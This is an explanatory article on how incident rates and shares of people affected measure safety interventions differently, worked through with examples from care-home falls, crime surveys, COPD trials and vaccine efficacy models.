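# Incident rates and the share of people affected as measures of safety interventions

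## What an incident rate and a share of people affected each count

An incident rate and a share of people affected both measure how much harm occurs in a group, so both can be used to measure how well a safety intervention reduces it. The rate is the number of events, such as falls, robberies or unsafe replies from a chatbot, divided by the time or the amount of use in which they could have happened. The share is the proportion of people in the group who had at least one event in a stated period. The two measures often move together, but they can rank the same interventions in opposite order.

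Suppose a company runs three care homes with 100 similar residents in each, and records every fall for a year. The first home changes nothing. Twenty of its residents fall once and another twenty fall five times each, which makes 120 falls. The second home supervises its frequent fallers closely, and each of them falls twice instead of five times. The third home offers balance classes, which help only the steadier residents. The twenty who would have fallen once do not fall at all, but the frequent fallers still fall five times each.

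| | No change | Supervision | Balance classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, each observed for one year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Falls | 120 | 60 | 100 |
| Residents who fell at least once | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Falls per resident per year | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Share of residents who fell | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Falls per resident who fell | 3 | 1.5 | 5 |

Supervision halves the number of falls, but just as many residents still fall at least once. The classes halve the number of residents who fall but prevent only a sixth of the falls. A manager who has to staff the response to each fall would prefer supervision, while one who wants as many residents as possible to avoid falling during the year would prefer the classes.

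### The basic measures

An event, or incident, is one occurrence of the harm in question. What counts as an occurrence depends partly on the definition chosen. In *Falls in Older People*, Lord, Sherrington and colleagues describe a 1987 definition of a fall that excludes falls due to a violent blow, loss of consciousness, a stroke or a seizure, and a later European definition that includes falls from every cause. The later definition would count more falls among the same people in the same year. The count also depends on how falls are recorded. In hostels for older people in Sydney, reported falls rose by 32% when nurses recorded them systematically.

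Changing a survey's questionnaire can by itself change the incident rate it produces. In 2024 the US National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of people about crimes they have experienced, gave half its sample the old questionnaire and half a redesigned one. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older from the old version. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports a 2024 rate of 28.7 from the new version. A comparison of two interventions therefore needs the same definition and recording method for both.

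One event can also harm several people. The crime survey counts the robbery of two people together as one incident but two victimizations. Comparing events with people affected requires counting each event once for each person harmed, as the survey does for victimizations.

Person-time is the sum of the time each participant was under observation. In each care home it is 100 residents × 1 year = 100 person-years. Where people join late or leave early, researchers add up each person's own time. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which ten people contribute between 4 and 12 months each during one year, for a total of 87 person-months instead of 120. Some of them stop contributing time when they fall ill, because the chapter counts only new cases and someone who already has the disease cannot become one. Falls and robberies can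 happen to the same person more than once, so someone who has fallen or been robbed keeps contributing time.

An incident rate is the number of events divided by person-time. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of medical trials, gives the example of 18 heart attacks in 314 person-years, which is 0.057 per person-year or 5.7 per 100 person-years. The rate can also use a measure of exposure other than time. For example, 30 unsafe replies in 10,000 chatbot messages is a rate of 3 per 1,000 messages.

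A weakness of person-time is that it treats all time as interchangeable. A hundred people observed for one month and one person observed for a hundred months both supply 100 person-months, but observing one person reveals very little about how risk varies across a population.

The rate ratio is the rate with the intervention divided by the rate without it. For supervision it is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, and for the balance classes it is 1.0 / 1.2 = 0.83. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. The unit of time cancels out, so months and years give the same ratio.

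The share affected is the number of people who have at least one event during a set period, called the observation window, divided by the total number of people. In the unchanged home, 40 of 100 people have at least one event in one year, so the share is 40%. The risk ratio is the share with the intervention divided by the share without it, which is 40% / 40% = 1 for supervision and 20% / 40% = 0.5 for the classes.

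Published work does not always use these terms so consistently. CDC's *Measures of Risk*, a training text from the US public health agency, lists risk, attack rate, incidence proportion and cumulative incidence as names for the share of people who develop a disease, so an "attack rate" is a proportion of people and has no time in its denominator. The falls literature can be even less consistent. Lord and colleagues use "incidence rate" both for the 32% of a group of Americans over 75 who fell at least once and for a nursing-home average of 170%, which means 1.7 falls per person per year and so cannot be a share of people. Higgins and colleagues try to reserve "rate" for events in a measured period, and falls researchers recommend that studies report falls, fallers and falls per person-year together.

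A common error is to divide the number of events by the number of people and report the result as the share affected. Suppose the 18 heart attacks occurred among 157 patients, observed for two years on average. If twelve patients had one heart attack and three had two, 15 people were affected, so the share is 15/157, or 9.6%, rather than 18/157, or 11.5%. The error is obvious when events are frequent. In a hypothetical example from Higgins and colleagues, 35 people with epilepsy have 63 seizures between them in a year, which would make the "share" 180%.

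What 18/157 does measure is the average number of events per person. That average is the link between the rate and the share.

### How the rate and the share are connected

Take a group of *N* people, of whom *K* have at least one event, with *E* events in all. Then

*E* / *N* = (*K* / *N*) × (*E* / *K*)

because *K* cancels. In words:

**events per person = share affected × events per affected person**

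In the unchanged care home this is 1.2 = 0.4 × 3. If everyone stays under observation for the same length of time, the rate is simply events per person divided by that time. Write the equation once for the group with the intervention and once for the group without it, divide one by the other, and the time cancels too:

**rate ratio = risk ratio × ratio of events per affected person**

For supervision, 0.5 = 1 × 0.5. For the balance classes, 0.83 = 0.5 × 1.67.

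The rate ratio and the risk ratio agree only when the average number of events per affected person is the same in both groups. This is always true of events that can happen to a person only once, such as death. For events that can recur, the rate ratio equals the risk ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' average events per affected person.

A value above 1 for that last factor, the ratio of falls per faller, is not evidence that an intervention harmed anybody. The factor compares two different sets of people, the fallers in one home and the fallers in another. With the balance classes, falls per faller rose from 3 to 5, although no resident fell more often than before. The classes prevented the falls of people who would have fallen once, which raised the average among the remaining fallers.

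Criminologists use the same identity but call events per person "incidence", the share affected "prevalence" and events per affected person "concentration". *Crime Concentrations* gives the example of a town of 1,000 people with 200 crimes in a year and 100 victims, which has an incidence of 0.2, a prevalence of 0.1 and a concentration of 2. *Counting Crimes*, a paper on 39 high-crime areas, says that official figures omit concentration more often than the other two measures. It argues that all three are needed to design and evaluate crime reduction strategies.

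An incident rate alone doesn't show how much of a drop comes from fewer victims and how much from fewer incidents per victim. In the United States, violent victimizations fell from 79.8 per 1,000 people in 1993 to 19.3 in 2010, a drop of 76%. Lauritsen and Rezey (2013) calculated in *Measuring the Prevalence of Crime with the National Crime Victimization Survey* that the number of people per 1,000 with at least one violent victimization fell from 29.3 to 10.8 over the same years, a drop of 63%. Victimizations per victim fell from 2.7 to 1.8. As ratios of 2010 to 1993, the incident rate (0.24) equals the share of people victimized (0.37) times victimizations per victim (0.66).

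The average can mislead about the typical victim. In 2010, 83% of victims reported a single victimization, and a minority who reported several raised the average to 1.8. The survey's statisticians count at most ten events in a series of similar crimes so that a few extreme reports don't swing the rate. The share of people affected needs no cap because it counts each victim once, however many events they report.

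Tapp and Coen report that 1.45% of people experienced at least one violent victimization in 2024. The rate was 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, or about 1.6 per victim. For property crime, the survey counts victimizations of households rather than of individual people. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* reports 97.6 property victimizations per 1,000 households and says 7.34% of households experienced at least one, which is about 1.3 per affected household.

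The simple form of the identity depends on equal follow-up. Lord and colleagues cite a year-long study of 12 nursing homes in which 548 of 1,228 residents had 1,585 falls during 1,003 person-years. So 45% of residents fell, an average of 2.9 times each, which works out to 1.29 falls per resident. The rate was higher, at 1,585 / 1,003 = 1.58 falls per person-year, because the average resident was observed for only about ten months (0.82 of a year). If residents in one arm of a trial leave sooner than those in the other, follow-up time no longer cancels from the ratio.

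### What "prevalence" means

In epidemiology, prevalence is usually the share of people who have a condition, whenever it began. Point prevalence counts people who have it on a single date, while period prevalence counts those who have it at any time within an interval. In a CDC example, ten of 20 people were ill at some time during a year, so the period prevalence was 50%. Six of the ten were already ill when the year started, so an intervention that prevented every new case from the first day would still have left a period prevalence of 30%. Prevalence in this sense depends on how long a condition lasts as well as on how often it starts.

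Crime statisticians use "prevalence" more narrowly, to mean the share of people with at least one event in the window. For brief harms such as falls, the two senses give the same figure because no old cases carry over into the window. The same is almost true of influenza. If 400 of 5,000 students in a university's dormitories have it at some point in a term, the period prevalence is 8%, and a student who catches it twice counts once. For lasting conditions such as diabetes or chronic pain, the two senses differ, and "share affected" is the safer term for the share of people with a new event.

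Online platforms use "prevalence" in another way. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines it as the share of content views that were of material violating its rules. This measure counts views rather than people, so one user who sees ten such posts adds as much to it as ten users who see one each.

### Denominators and windows

A count alone can be enough to act on when the expected number is zero. Six cases of meningococcal meningitis among students at Oregon State University in 2017/18 were enough to prompt a vaccination requirement. But comparing counts requires a denominator. A thousand cases of influenza in Ashland, New Hampshire, and 100,000 in New York City can't be ranked until the populations are known. Likewise, the care home with 60 falls had half the rate of the home with 120 only because both supplied 100 person-years. If the supervised home had been half empty, with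 50 person-years, its 60 falls would have meant a rate of 1.2 per person-year, the same as the other home's.

A share needs a stated time window for a similar reason. Two cases of breast cancer per 100 women in one week would be an emergency, according to the Oregon State University chapter, while two per 100 in twenty years would almost certainly not call for intervention. The share can only stay level or rise as the window lengthens, because anyone who has had an event stays counted.

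Even careful official statistics can contain mistakes about the window. The US crime survey interviews people every six months, and some people give only one interview in a year. Until the figures for 2023, the survey's estimate of the yearly share counted these people as unharmed if that interview turned up no crime, although they might have been victims in the other half of the year. *A New Measure of Prevalence for the National Crime Victimization Survey* (Berg and Tapp, 2024) corrected this and two other sources of bias, which raised the estimated share of people who experienced violent crime in 2022 from 1.24% to 1.51%. The shares for 1993 and 2010 also came from the old method, so the true numbers of victimizations per victim in those years were probably somewhat lower than 2.7 and 1.8.

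A share of people affected cannot be converted from one time window to another the way a rate can. A rate of 0.1 falls per person-month is 1.2 per person-year if the pace holds. But if 10% of residents fall each month, the yearly share could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. It is 10% if the same residents fall every month. If each month's falls happen to residents who have not fallen before, every resident has fallen by the end of the tenth month.

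## How the share affected follows from the rate

Predicting the share affected from the rate requires a statistical model of how events are distributed across people. Under such models, the rate ratio and the risk ratio differ even when an intervention cuts everyone's rate by the same proportion. So a gap between the two ratios is not in itself evidence that the intervention helped some people more than others.

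### When everyone has the same rate

The simplest model, the Poisson model, assumes that everyone has the same constant underlying rate and that one event does not change the probability of another. People's counts still differ, but only by chance.

Suppose people have two falls a year on average. The chance of a fall on any one day is then about 2/365, and the chance of getting through all 365 days without one is (1 − 2/365)^365, or about 13.5%. Dividing the year into ever shorter intervals brings this figure to exp(−2), which is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −2. For a mean of *m* events per person in the window, the chance of having none is exp(−*m*), so

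**share affected = 1 − exp(−*m*)**

The table applies the formula to three interventions, each of which lowers everyone's rate by 25% to 29%.

| Mean events per person, without and with the intervention | Rate ratio | Share affected without | Share affected with | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.15 | 0.75 | 18.1% | 13.9% | 0.77 |
| 2 and 1.5 | 0.75 | 86.5% | 77.7% | 0.90 |
| 7 and 5 | 0.71 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.99 |

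The two ratios nearly agree when events are rare. But when the average person has seven events, an intervention that prevents two of them barely changes the share affected. The share is saturated, meaning that nearly everyone has at least one event with or without the intervention.

In the middle row, people have a mean of two events each, and the intervention prevents each event with a probability of 25%. Of 1,000 such people, 271 would have exactly one event without the intervention, and it spares a quarter of them, or 68. Another 271 would have two events, and the intervention spares them only if it prevents both. The probability of that is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, so it spares 17 of them. It spares about three of the 180 who would have three events, and probably none of the 143 who would have four or more. In total, the intervention prevents 500 of 2,000 events but spares only 88 of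 865 people. Most of its benefit goes to people who still have at least one event but have fewer than they would have had. The average number of events per affected person falls from 2.31 to 1.93.

When the mean is 0.2 events per person, 90% of the people affected have exactly one event, so preventing an event usually means one fewer person is affected.

In a starker example from vaccine research, Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, considers a vaccine that halves the chance of infection at each exposure. It protects about half of the people who are exposed once. Someone exposed nine times escapes infection only if the vaccine works all nine times, which has a 0.5^9, or 0.2%, chance of happening.

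### The effect of a longer window

The mean *m* is the rate multiplied by the length of the window, so a longer study puts the same intervention in a lower row of the table above. If the rate is 0.5 events per person-year without an intervention and 0.35 with it, the rate ratio is 0.70 however long the study runs.

| Window | Share affected without | Share affected with | Risk ratio | Fewer people affected, per 100 |
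|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 39.3% | 29.5% | 0.75 | 9.8 |
| 5 years | 91.8% | 82.6% | 0.90 | 9.2 |
| 10 years | 99.3% | 97.0% | 0.98 | 2.3 |

The intervention is assumed to work equally well throughout, but the risk ratios alone could suggest that it wears off. The figure in the last column peaks at about 13 people per 100 after roughly two years and four months, then falls because many people who had avoided an event until then go on to have their first. The number of events prevented keeps growing by 15 a year for every 100 people.

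*Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* (White, Griffin and colleagues, 2010) derives the same result for a malaria vaccine that gives everyone the same partial protection. The vaccine's measured efficacy against ever becoming infected approaches zero as the trial gets longer, while its efficacy against the rate of infection stays constant. The paper reports that malaria vaccine researchers have largely settled on rate-based measures for this reason.

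Long trials of other treatments can show the same pattern. *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (Röver, Andreas and Friede, 2013) tabulates trials of inhaled drugs for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with repeated flare-ups. In one four-year trial, patients on placebo had 0.85 flare-ups a year and patients on the drug had 0.73, a rate ratio of 0.86. But 68% of the placebo group and 67% of the drug group had at least one flare-up, a risk ratio of 0.98.

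Some reviews of COPD drugs compare the odds of being affected, which are the number of people affected divided by the number unaffected. This does not solve the problem, because under the Poisson model the odds ratio exaggerates the effect on the rate as events become common. With means of 2 and 1.5, the rate ratio is 0.75 and the risk ratio is 0.90, but the odds ratio is 0.54.

### When some people have higher rates than others

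Real groups rarely fit the Poisson model. For *Development of a personalized fall rate prediction model in community-dwelling older adults*, Wapp, Biver and colleagues (2023) asked 604 people in the Geneva area, most of them in their late sixties, how often they had fallen in the past 12 months. The mean was 1.04 falls. The Poisson formula predicts from this mean that 65% of people fell at least once, but only 48.7% did. Four years later the mean was 0.70, and the formula predicts 50%, but the actual share was 38.7%.

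Fewer people fell than the model predicts because falls were concentrated among some people, and chance alone does not explain this. People who reported five or more falls in the first survey reported about ten times as many in the second as people who reported none in the first (95% confidence interval 6 to 17 times).

Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that counts vary more between people than chance would produce if everyone had the same rate. The usual model is the gamma-Poisson model, which Kuramoto, Sobolev and Donaldson (2008) describe in *On reporting results from randomized controlled trials with recurrent events*. Each person has a multiplier, called frailty, so someone with a frailty of 2 has events at twice the average rate. Frailties average 1 across the group and follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. Given a person's own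 rate, their events follow the Poisson model. The counts in the whole group then follow a negative binomial distribution.

The variance of the frailties, written θ (theta), measures how much people differ. At θ = 0 everyone has the same rate and the model reduces to the Poisson. At θ = 1 the standard deviation of people's rates equals their mean. About 39% of people then have less than half the average rate, 14% have more than twice the average, and the most event-prone fifth can expect to have about 52% of all events. The variance of the counts is *m*(1 + θ*m*), compared with *m* in the Poisson model. The share affected becomes

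**share affected = 1 − (1 + θ*m*)^(−1/θ)**

The mean and the share together determine θ. It is about 1.25 for the Geneva falls in the first survey and 1.4 in the second. Röver and colleagues found a 95% confidence interval for θ of 0.30 to 1.04 for flare-ups among placebo patients in a 48-week COPD trial.

Researchers use "dispersion parameter" both for θ and for its reciprocal, *k* = 1/θ, as Lloyd-Smith (2007) notes in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*. A value of 0.1 therefore means that people are much alike if it refers to θ, but that they differ greatly if it refers to *k*.

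For a given mean rate, differences in the rate between people always lower the share affected. White and colleagues explain why with mosquito bites. A bite on someone who is already infected adds nothing to the number of people infected, so a fixed number of bites infects the most people when the bites are spread evenly.

The effect on the risk ratio is less simple. The next table again assumes that the intervention cuts everyone's rate by the same proportion.

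| Mean events per person, without and with | Rate ratio | Risk ratio if θ = 0 | Risk ratio if θ = 1 | Risk ratio if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 2 and 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 7 and 5 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

When events are rare on average, differences in risk between people push the risk ratio towards 1, because more of the events happen to people who have several, and preventing one of those events still leaves the person affected. When events are common, these differences move the risk ratio away from 1, because even a group with a high average includes low-risk people whom the intervention can still keep from having any events. Overdispersion therefore weakens saturation but does not remove it.

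### Simulated trials

Herbison, Robertson and McKenzie (2015), in *Do alternative methods for analysing count data produce similar estimates?*, tested how much the choice of measure matters in trials of realistic size. They simulated trials that followed about 100 people in each group for a year, and removed about 20% of participants at random before the end. They used four event rates, three amounts of overdispersion, and an intervention that either did nothing or cut the rate by roughly 30%. For each combination they generated 10,000 trials and analysed every trial in nine ways, including three versions of the rate ratio, the risk ratio, three analyses of the time until events, and ratios of mean and median counts.

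The table gives the results for an effective intervention without overdispersion. The ranges cover the middle 95% of simulated trials.

| Mean events per person, without and with | Median rate ratio (range) | Median risk ratio (range) | Risk ratio from the Poisson formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.15 | 0.75 (0.36–1.49) | 0.77 (0.37–1.47) | 0.77 |
| 0.5 and 0.35 | 0.70 (0.44–1.08) | 0.75 (0.50–1.11) | 0.75 |
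| 2 and 1.5 | 0.75 (0.60–0.93) | 0.90 (0.79–1.02) | 0.90 |
| 7 and 5 | 0.71 (0.62–0.82) | 1.00 (0.97–1.01) | 0.99 |

The risk ratio was on average 0.01 closer to 1 than the rate ratio in the top row, and 0.05, 0.15 and 0.29 closer in the rows below. Its range also narrowed as events became more common. In the bottom row, a trial of an intervention that prevents more than a quarter of all events would typically report a risk ratio of 1.00 with little apparent uncertainty, because saturation hides the effect. When the intervention did nothing, all the methods gave similar results, so saturation doesn't create a false effect.

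Herbison and colleagues conclude that reviewers should not pool risk ratios with rate ratios once the mean exceeds 0.5 events per person. They add that comparing the shares of people affected is then likely to underestimate the difference between treatments. This is true for the effect on the number of events, but the risk ratio of 0.90 in the third row is a correct estimate of the effect on the number of people affected.

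Overdispersion changed these results little, except in the top row, where it widened the average gap from 0.01 to about 0.05. But the simulated overdispersion was mild. Even at its highest level in the scenario with the most events, 60% of people had a mean of 7 events and 40% had a mean of 10, which gives a θ of about 0.03. The simulated groups had none of the low-risk people who kept the risk ratio near 0.95 in the gamma-Poisson calculation, so the simulations probably overstate saturation in a real group with that many events.

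The ratio from analyses of the time to the first event also drifted towards 1, reaching 0.97 in the bottom row. In theory, it should equal the rate ratio at any mean if rates are constant over time and the same for everyone in a group. The way the simulation placed events in time probably explains the drift.

Herbison and colleagues also obtained individual records from eight trials of exercise to prevent falls. The pooled rate ratio was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.90) and the pooled risk ratio was 0.92 (0.84 to 1.01). The same data therefore showed a clear reduction in the rate of falls but an uncertain reduction in the share of people who fell.

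### Testing whether the effect was uneven

Since an equal effect on everyone already separates the two ratios, the useful comparison is between the observed risk ratio and the one that an equal effect would produce. The calculation needs only the control group's mean and share affected, the rate ratio, and the observed risk ratio with its confidence interval:

1. Find the θ at which the gamma-Poisson formula turns the control group's mean into its observed share affected. No direct formula exists, but a spreadsheet can find the value by trial and error.
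2. Multiply the control group's mean by the rate ratio, and put the result into the formula with the same θ. Cutting everyone's rate by the same proportion leaves the relative differences between people, and therefore θ, unchanged.
3. Divide the resulting share by the control group's share. This is the predicted risk ratio.
4. Check whether the prediction lies inside the confidence interval of the observed risk ratio.

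In the unchanged home, one of the three care homes described earlier, residents had a mean of 1.2 falls and 40% of them fell, which gives a θ of about 3. Balance classes had a rate ratio of 0.83. With that θ, an equal effect on every resident would give a risk ratio of 0.93, but the observed risk ratio was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.79). The classes kept far more residents from falling at all than an equal effect would have, which suggests that they worked mainly for residents who would otherwise have fallen only once or twice.

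Supervision had a rate ratio of 0.5, for which the predicted risk ratio is 0.73 if everyone benefits equally. The observed risk ratio was 1.00, which suggests that the benefit was concentrated among frequent fallers. But with 100 residents per home, the confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 1.40 and just includes the prediction. With 1,000 residents per home and the same proportions, it would run from 0.90 to 1.11 and exclude the prediction. A small trial can therefore fail to detect that an effect was very uneven, so a prediction inside the interval doesn't prove that everyone benefited equally.

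The prediction is uncertain because it depends on estimates of the rate ratio and θ. Repeating the calculation at both ends of the rate ratio's confidence interval shows roughly how much this matters. A more exact method is to simulate many trials with an equal effect and count how often they produce a gap as large as the observed one. Lloyd-Smith found in simulations that estimates of θ from small samples tend to make people look more alike than they are, and that confidence intervals for θ are usually too narrow.

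However, errors in θ often have little effect on the predicted risk ratio. *Association between visit-to-visit glycated hemoglobin A1c variability and recurrent falls* (Hu and Shao, 2026) recorded 240 falls among 286 older people with diabetes, of whom 127 fell at least once. The mean and the share give a θ of about 1.15, while the variance of the individual counts gives about 0.6. For an intervention with a rate ratio of 0.70, the predicted risk ratio would be 0.81 with the higher value and 0.80 with the lower. Even the Poisson model would give 0.78. The value of θ matters more when nearly everyone is affected, as in the earlier example with means of 7 and 5.

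The gamma distribution is also only an approximation. When fitted to the first Geneva survey, it predicts that 25% of people fell at least twice, but the actual share was 20%. The basic model also assumes that each person's rate stays constant, which Kuramoto and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The test requires similar follow-up in both groups as well. A gap slightly beyond the confidence interval is therefore weak evidence of an uneven effect.

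Researchers who have the mean and the share for both groups can also estimate θ separately in each and compare the values. Röver and colleagues did this across their COPD trials and found no evidence that θ differed between treatment and placebo groups, although they warn that summary data may be too coarse for a firm conclusion. The eight exercise trials are also compatible with an equal effect. Their control groups averaged about one fall per person, so if θ was similar to that in Geneva, a rate ratio of 0.78 predicts a risk ratio of about 0.88, which is within the observed interval of 0.84 to 1.01.

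## How the effect is spread across people

An intervention that prevents a third of all events might leave as many people affected as before, or it might spare most of them. The result depends on whose events it prevents. Consider 1,000 people over one year. Without any intervention, 800 of them have no event, 150 have one and 50 have nine each, which makes 600 events among 200 people. Five interventions would change these numbers in different ways:

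- A helps only the 50 people with nine events, who now have five each.
- B prevents all the single events and does nothing for the other 50 people.
- C protects a random third of the 1,000 people completely and has no effect on the rest.
- D prevents 100 of the single events but gives each of the 50 people with nine events two more.
- E prevents each event with a probability of one in three, whoever it would have happened to.

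| | Events | People affected | Rate ratio | Risk ratio | Events per affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 600 | 200 | – | – | 3 |
| A | 400 | 200 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2 |
| B | 450 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 9 |
| C | 400 | 133 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3 |
| D | 600 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 6 |
| E | 400 | 150 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 2.7 |

A, C and E each prevent 200 events, so they would look the same in a trial that reported only the rate. But A spares nobody, while C spares 67 people and E spares 50. E spares fewer than C because it almost never prevents all the events of someone who would have had nine. In one trial, sending postcards to people treated for self-poisoning had an effect much like A's. There were far fewer repeat episodes, but nearly as many people had at least one.

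The risk ratio can look favourable even when an intervention harms people. D has the second-lowest risk ratio in the table, although the people who were already worst off now have eleven events each. D's rate ratio of 1.00 would normally be read as no effect. A rise in events per affected person doesn't reliably indicate harm either, since the rise is even larger under B, which harms nobody.

An intervention could harm some people in this way if it led them to take more risks. *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines* (Halloran, Struchiner and Longini, 1997) describes a hypothetical trial in which a vaccine halves the chance of infection at each contact, but vaccinated people know they are vaccinated and double their contacts. Each group of 5,000 people then has 100 infections, so the vaccine has no effect on either the rate or the share. Anyone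 who tripled their contacts would be more likely to be infected than without the vaccine.

### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

Vaccine researchers have studied the difference between C and E for decades. An all-or-nothing vaccine works like C, protecting some people fully and others not at all, while a leaky vaccine works like E, reducing everyone's risk by the same proportion at each exposure. A vaccine with 50% efficacy could be of either kind.

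Vaccine efficacy is 1 minus the ratio of some measure of infection in vaccinated people to the same measure in unvaccinated people, so a ratio of 0.5 means an efficacy of 50%. The measure can be the infection rate or the share of people infected. In vaccine research, the rate usually counts only first infections, and people stop contributing person-time once they catch the disease.

Smith, Rodrigues and Fine (1984) worked out how the two versions of efficacy change over time, and Middleton, Eales and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *Incorporating vaccine effects into epidemiological models*. For an all-or-nothing vaccine, efficacy based on the share of people affected stays constant, while efficacy based on the rate rises towards 100%. For a leaky vaccine, efficacy based on the rate stays constant, while efficacy based on the share falls towards zero.

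The table shows this for two vaccines with 50% efficacy, one of each kind, when unvaccinated people catch the disease at a constant rate of 0.5 per person-year. The share is the proportion of people infected so far, and the rate is the infection rate at that moment among those not yet infected.

| Time since vaccination | Leaky, by share | Leaky, by rate | All-or-nothing, by share | All-or-nothing, by rate |
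|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 44% | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 years | 38% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 5 years | 22% | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| 10 years | 8% | 50% | 50% | 99% |

The leaky vaccine's efficacy by share falls because of saturation. The all-or-nothing vaccine's efficacy by share cannot fall this way, because half of the vaccinated people can never catch the disease and the other half catch it at the same rate as unvaccinated people. The share infected is therefore always half that of the unvaccinated group.

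The all-or-nothing vaccine's efficacy by rate rises even though nobody becomes better protected, because the people it failed to protect gradually get infected and leave the comparison. Of 1,000 vaccinated people, 500 have full protection. After five years, only about 41 of the other 500 have escaped infection. The rate is then an average over 541 uninfected people, of whom only 41 are at risk, so it is about 8% of the rate among unvaccinated people who have not yet caught the disease.

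That rise depends on counting only first events. If a trial counts every event of a harm that can recur, the rate ratio under an intervention like C stays at 0.67 for as long as the protection lasts, because the protected people have no events and everyone else has them at the usual rate. The rate ratio also stays at 0.67 under E, but the risk ratio moves towards 1 under E while staying constant under C. So if a trial of a recurring harm finds a steady rate ratio and a risk ratio that moves towards 1 as follow-up lengthens, partial protection for many people is a likelier explanation than full protection for a few.

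### When exposure and response vary

Few real interventions are purely leaky or purely all-or-nothing, and people also differ in how often they are exposed. White and colleagues calculated the efficacy that would be measured in a malaria trial in such cases if the vaccine's true protection, averaged over people, stayed the same. They compared trials in which everyone receives the same number of infectious mosquito bites with trials in which 20% of people receive 80% of the bites, or 5% receive 95%. The more uneven the bites, the lower the measured efficacy, even when it was calculated from the rate of first infections.

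Infection removes the most exposed people from the comparison, and it removes them faster from the unvaccinated group. People who are bitten often therefore become a larger proportion of those still uninfected in the vaccinated group, which raises that group's infection rate relative to the unvaccinated group's.

In Edlefsen's numerical example, a leaky vaccine halves everyone's risk at each exposure, and 5% of participants have a much higher risk than the others. If unvaccinated high-risk people have an infection rate of about 0.45 over the trial, compared with 0.04 for everyone else, the rate ratio rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. At a high-risk rate of 3, it rises to about 0.78, so the vaccine's efficacy appears to fall to 22% even though it stays at 50%. At a rate of 10, the ratio ends at only 0.54, because by then nearly all the high-risk people in both groups have caught the disease and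 the remaining participants have similar risks again.

Differences in how well people respond to the vaccine have the opposite effect. People with strong protection stay uninfected and keep adding person-time to the vaccinated group, which lowers its rate. White and colleagues found that a trial would overestimate the average protection per bite if it ignored these differences. They also proved that, for a given average protection, an all-or-nothing vaccine keeps the most people uninfected and a leaky vaccine keeps the fewest.

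Randomisation does not remove either bias. It makes the two groups alike at the start, but they become less alike as different people catch the disease in each group.

*Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation* (Nikas, Ahmed and Zarnitsyna, 2023) gives a rule for which effect is larger. If each person's own rate is constant, the average rate among people who have not yet caught the disease falls at a speed equal to the variance of their rates. Measured efficacy therefore falls when the variance divided by the mean is larger in the unvaccinated group, and rises when it is larger in the vaccinated group. Nikas and colleagues then simulated respiratory infections, using data on social contacts and antibody levels. Differences in exposure usually had the larger effect. Differences in vaccine response offset a median of 29% of that effect, but the figure ranged from under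 10% to over 100%, so the bias probably, but not certainly, runs in the direction set by differences in exposure.

Most of this bias comes from stopping the count at the first event. If events can recur, all of them are counted, and having one does not change a person's later risk, then nobody leaves the comparison after an event. In that case, an intervention that cuts everyone's rate by a third has a rate ratio of 0.67, however much people differ. If the intervention works better for some people than for others, the rate ratio is an average of their individual ratios, weighted by the number of events each person would have had without it. The 50 people with nine events each therefore have, together, three times as much influence on the rate ratio as the 150 people with one each.

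### Falling efficacy without waning protection

Measured efficacy can fall over time because protection is wearing off, but it can also fall when protection is constant. In a trial of the malaria vaccine RTS,S among children in Mozambique, efficacy against clinical malaria was 29.9% in the first six months, 16.8% in months 21 to 33, and 11.8% in months 33 to 45. White and colleagues say this decline could be due to waning protection, differences between children, or both. The 95% confidence intervals for the two later estimates (−2.5% to 32.4% and −20.1% to 35.2%) also include both zero efficacy and the initial 29.9%, so the data don't rule out no protection or no decline.

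The same mechanism can make an intervention look less effective in places where the harm is more common. Gomes, Gordon and Lalloo (2016), in *Clinical trials*, compared results across countries for vaccines against tuberculosis, rotavirus and malaria, and found lower efficacy where the disease was more frequent. They could reproduce this pattern with a model in which people's risks varied but the vaccine worked equally well everywhere. They accept that biological differences between populations may explain part of the pattern. But if their model is even partly right, a vaccine's average efficacy across countries is a poor predictor of its efficacy in any one of them.

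Estimated efficacy can even rise and fall from year to year. Pillai, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in pre-vaccination population immunity can contribute to variability in vaccine effectiveness*, simulated yearly epidemics in which a vaccine always gave 60% protection and most vaccinated people got vaccinated again the next year. Depending on the year, the estimated effectiveness was about 10 to 30 percentage points too low. Unvaccinated people caught the disease more often, and their immunity from infection outlasted the epidemic. This made the vaccine look weaker, because by the second year unvaccinated people were less susceptible than vaccinated people would have been without the vaccine.

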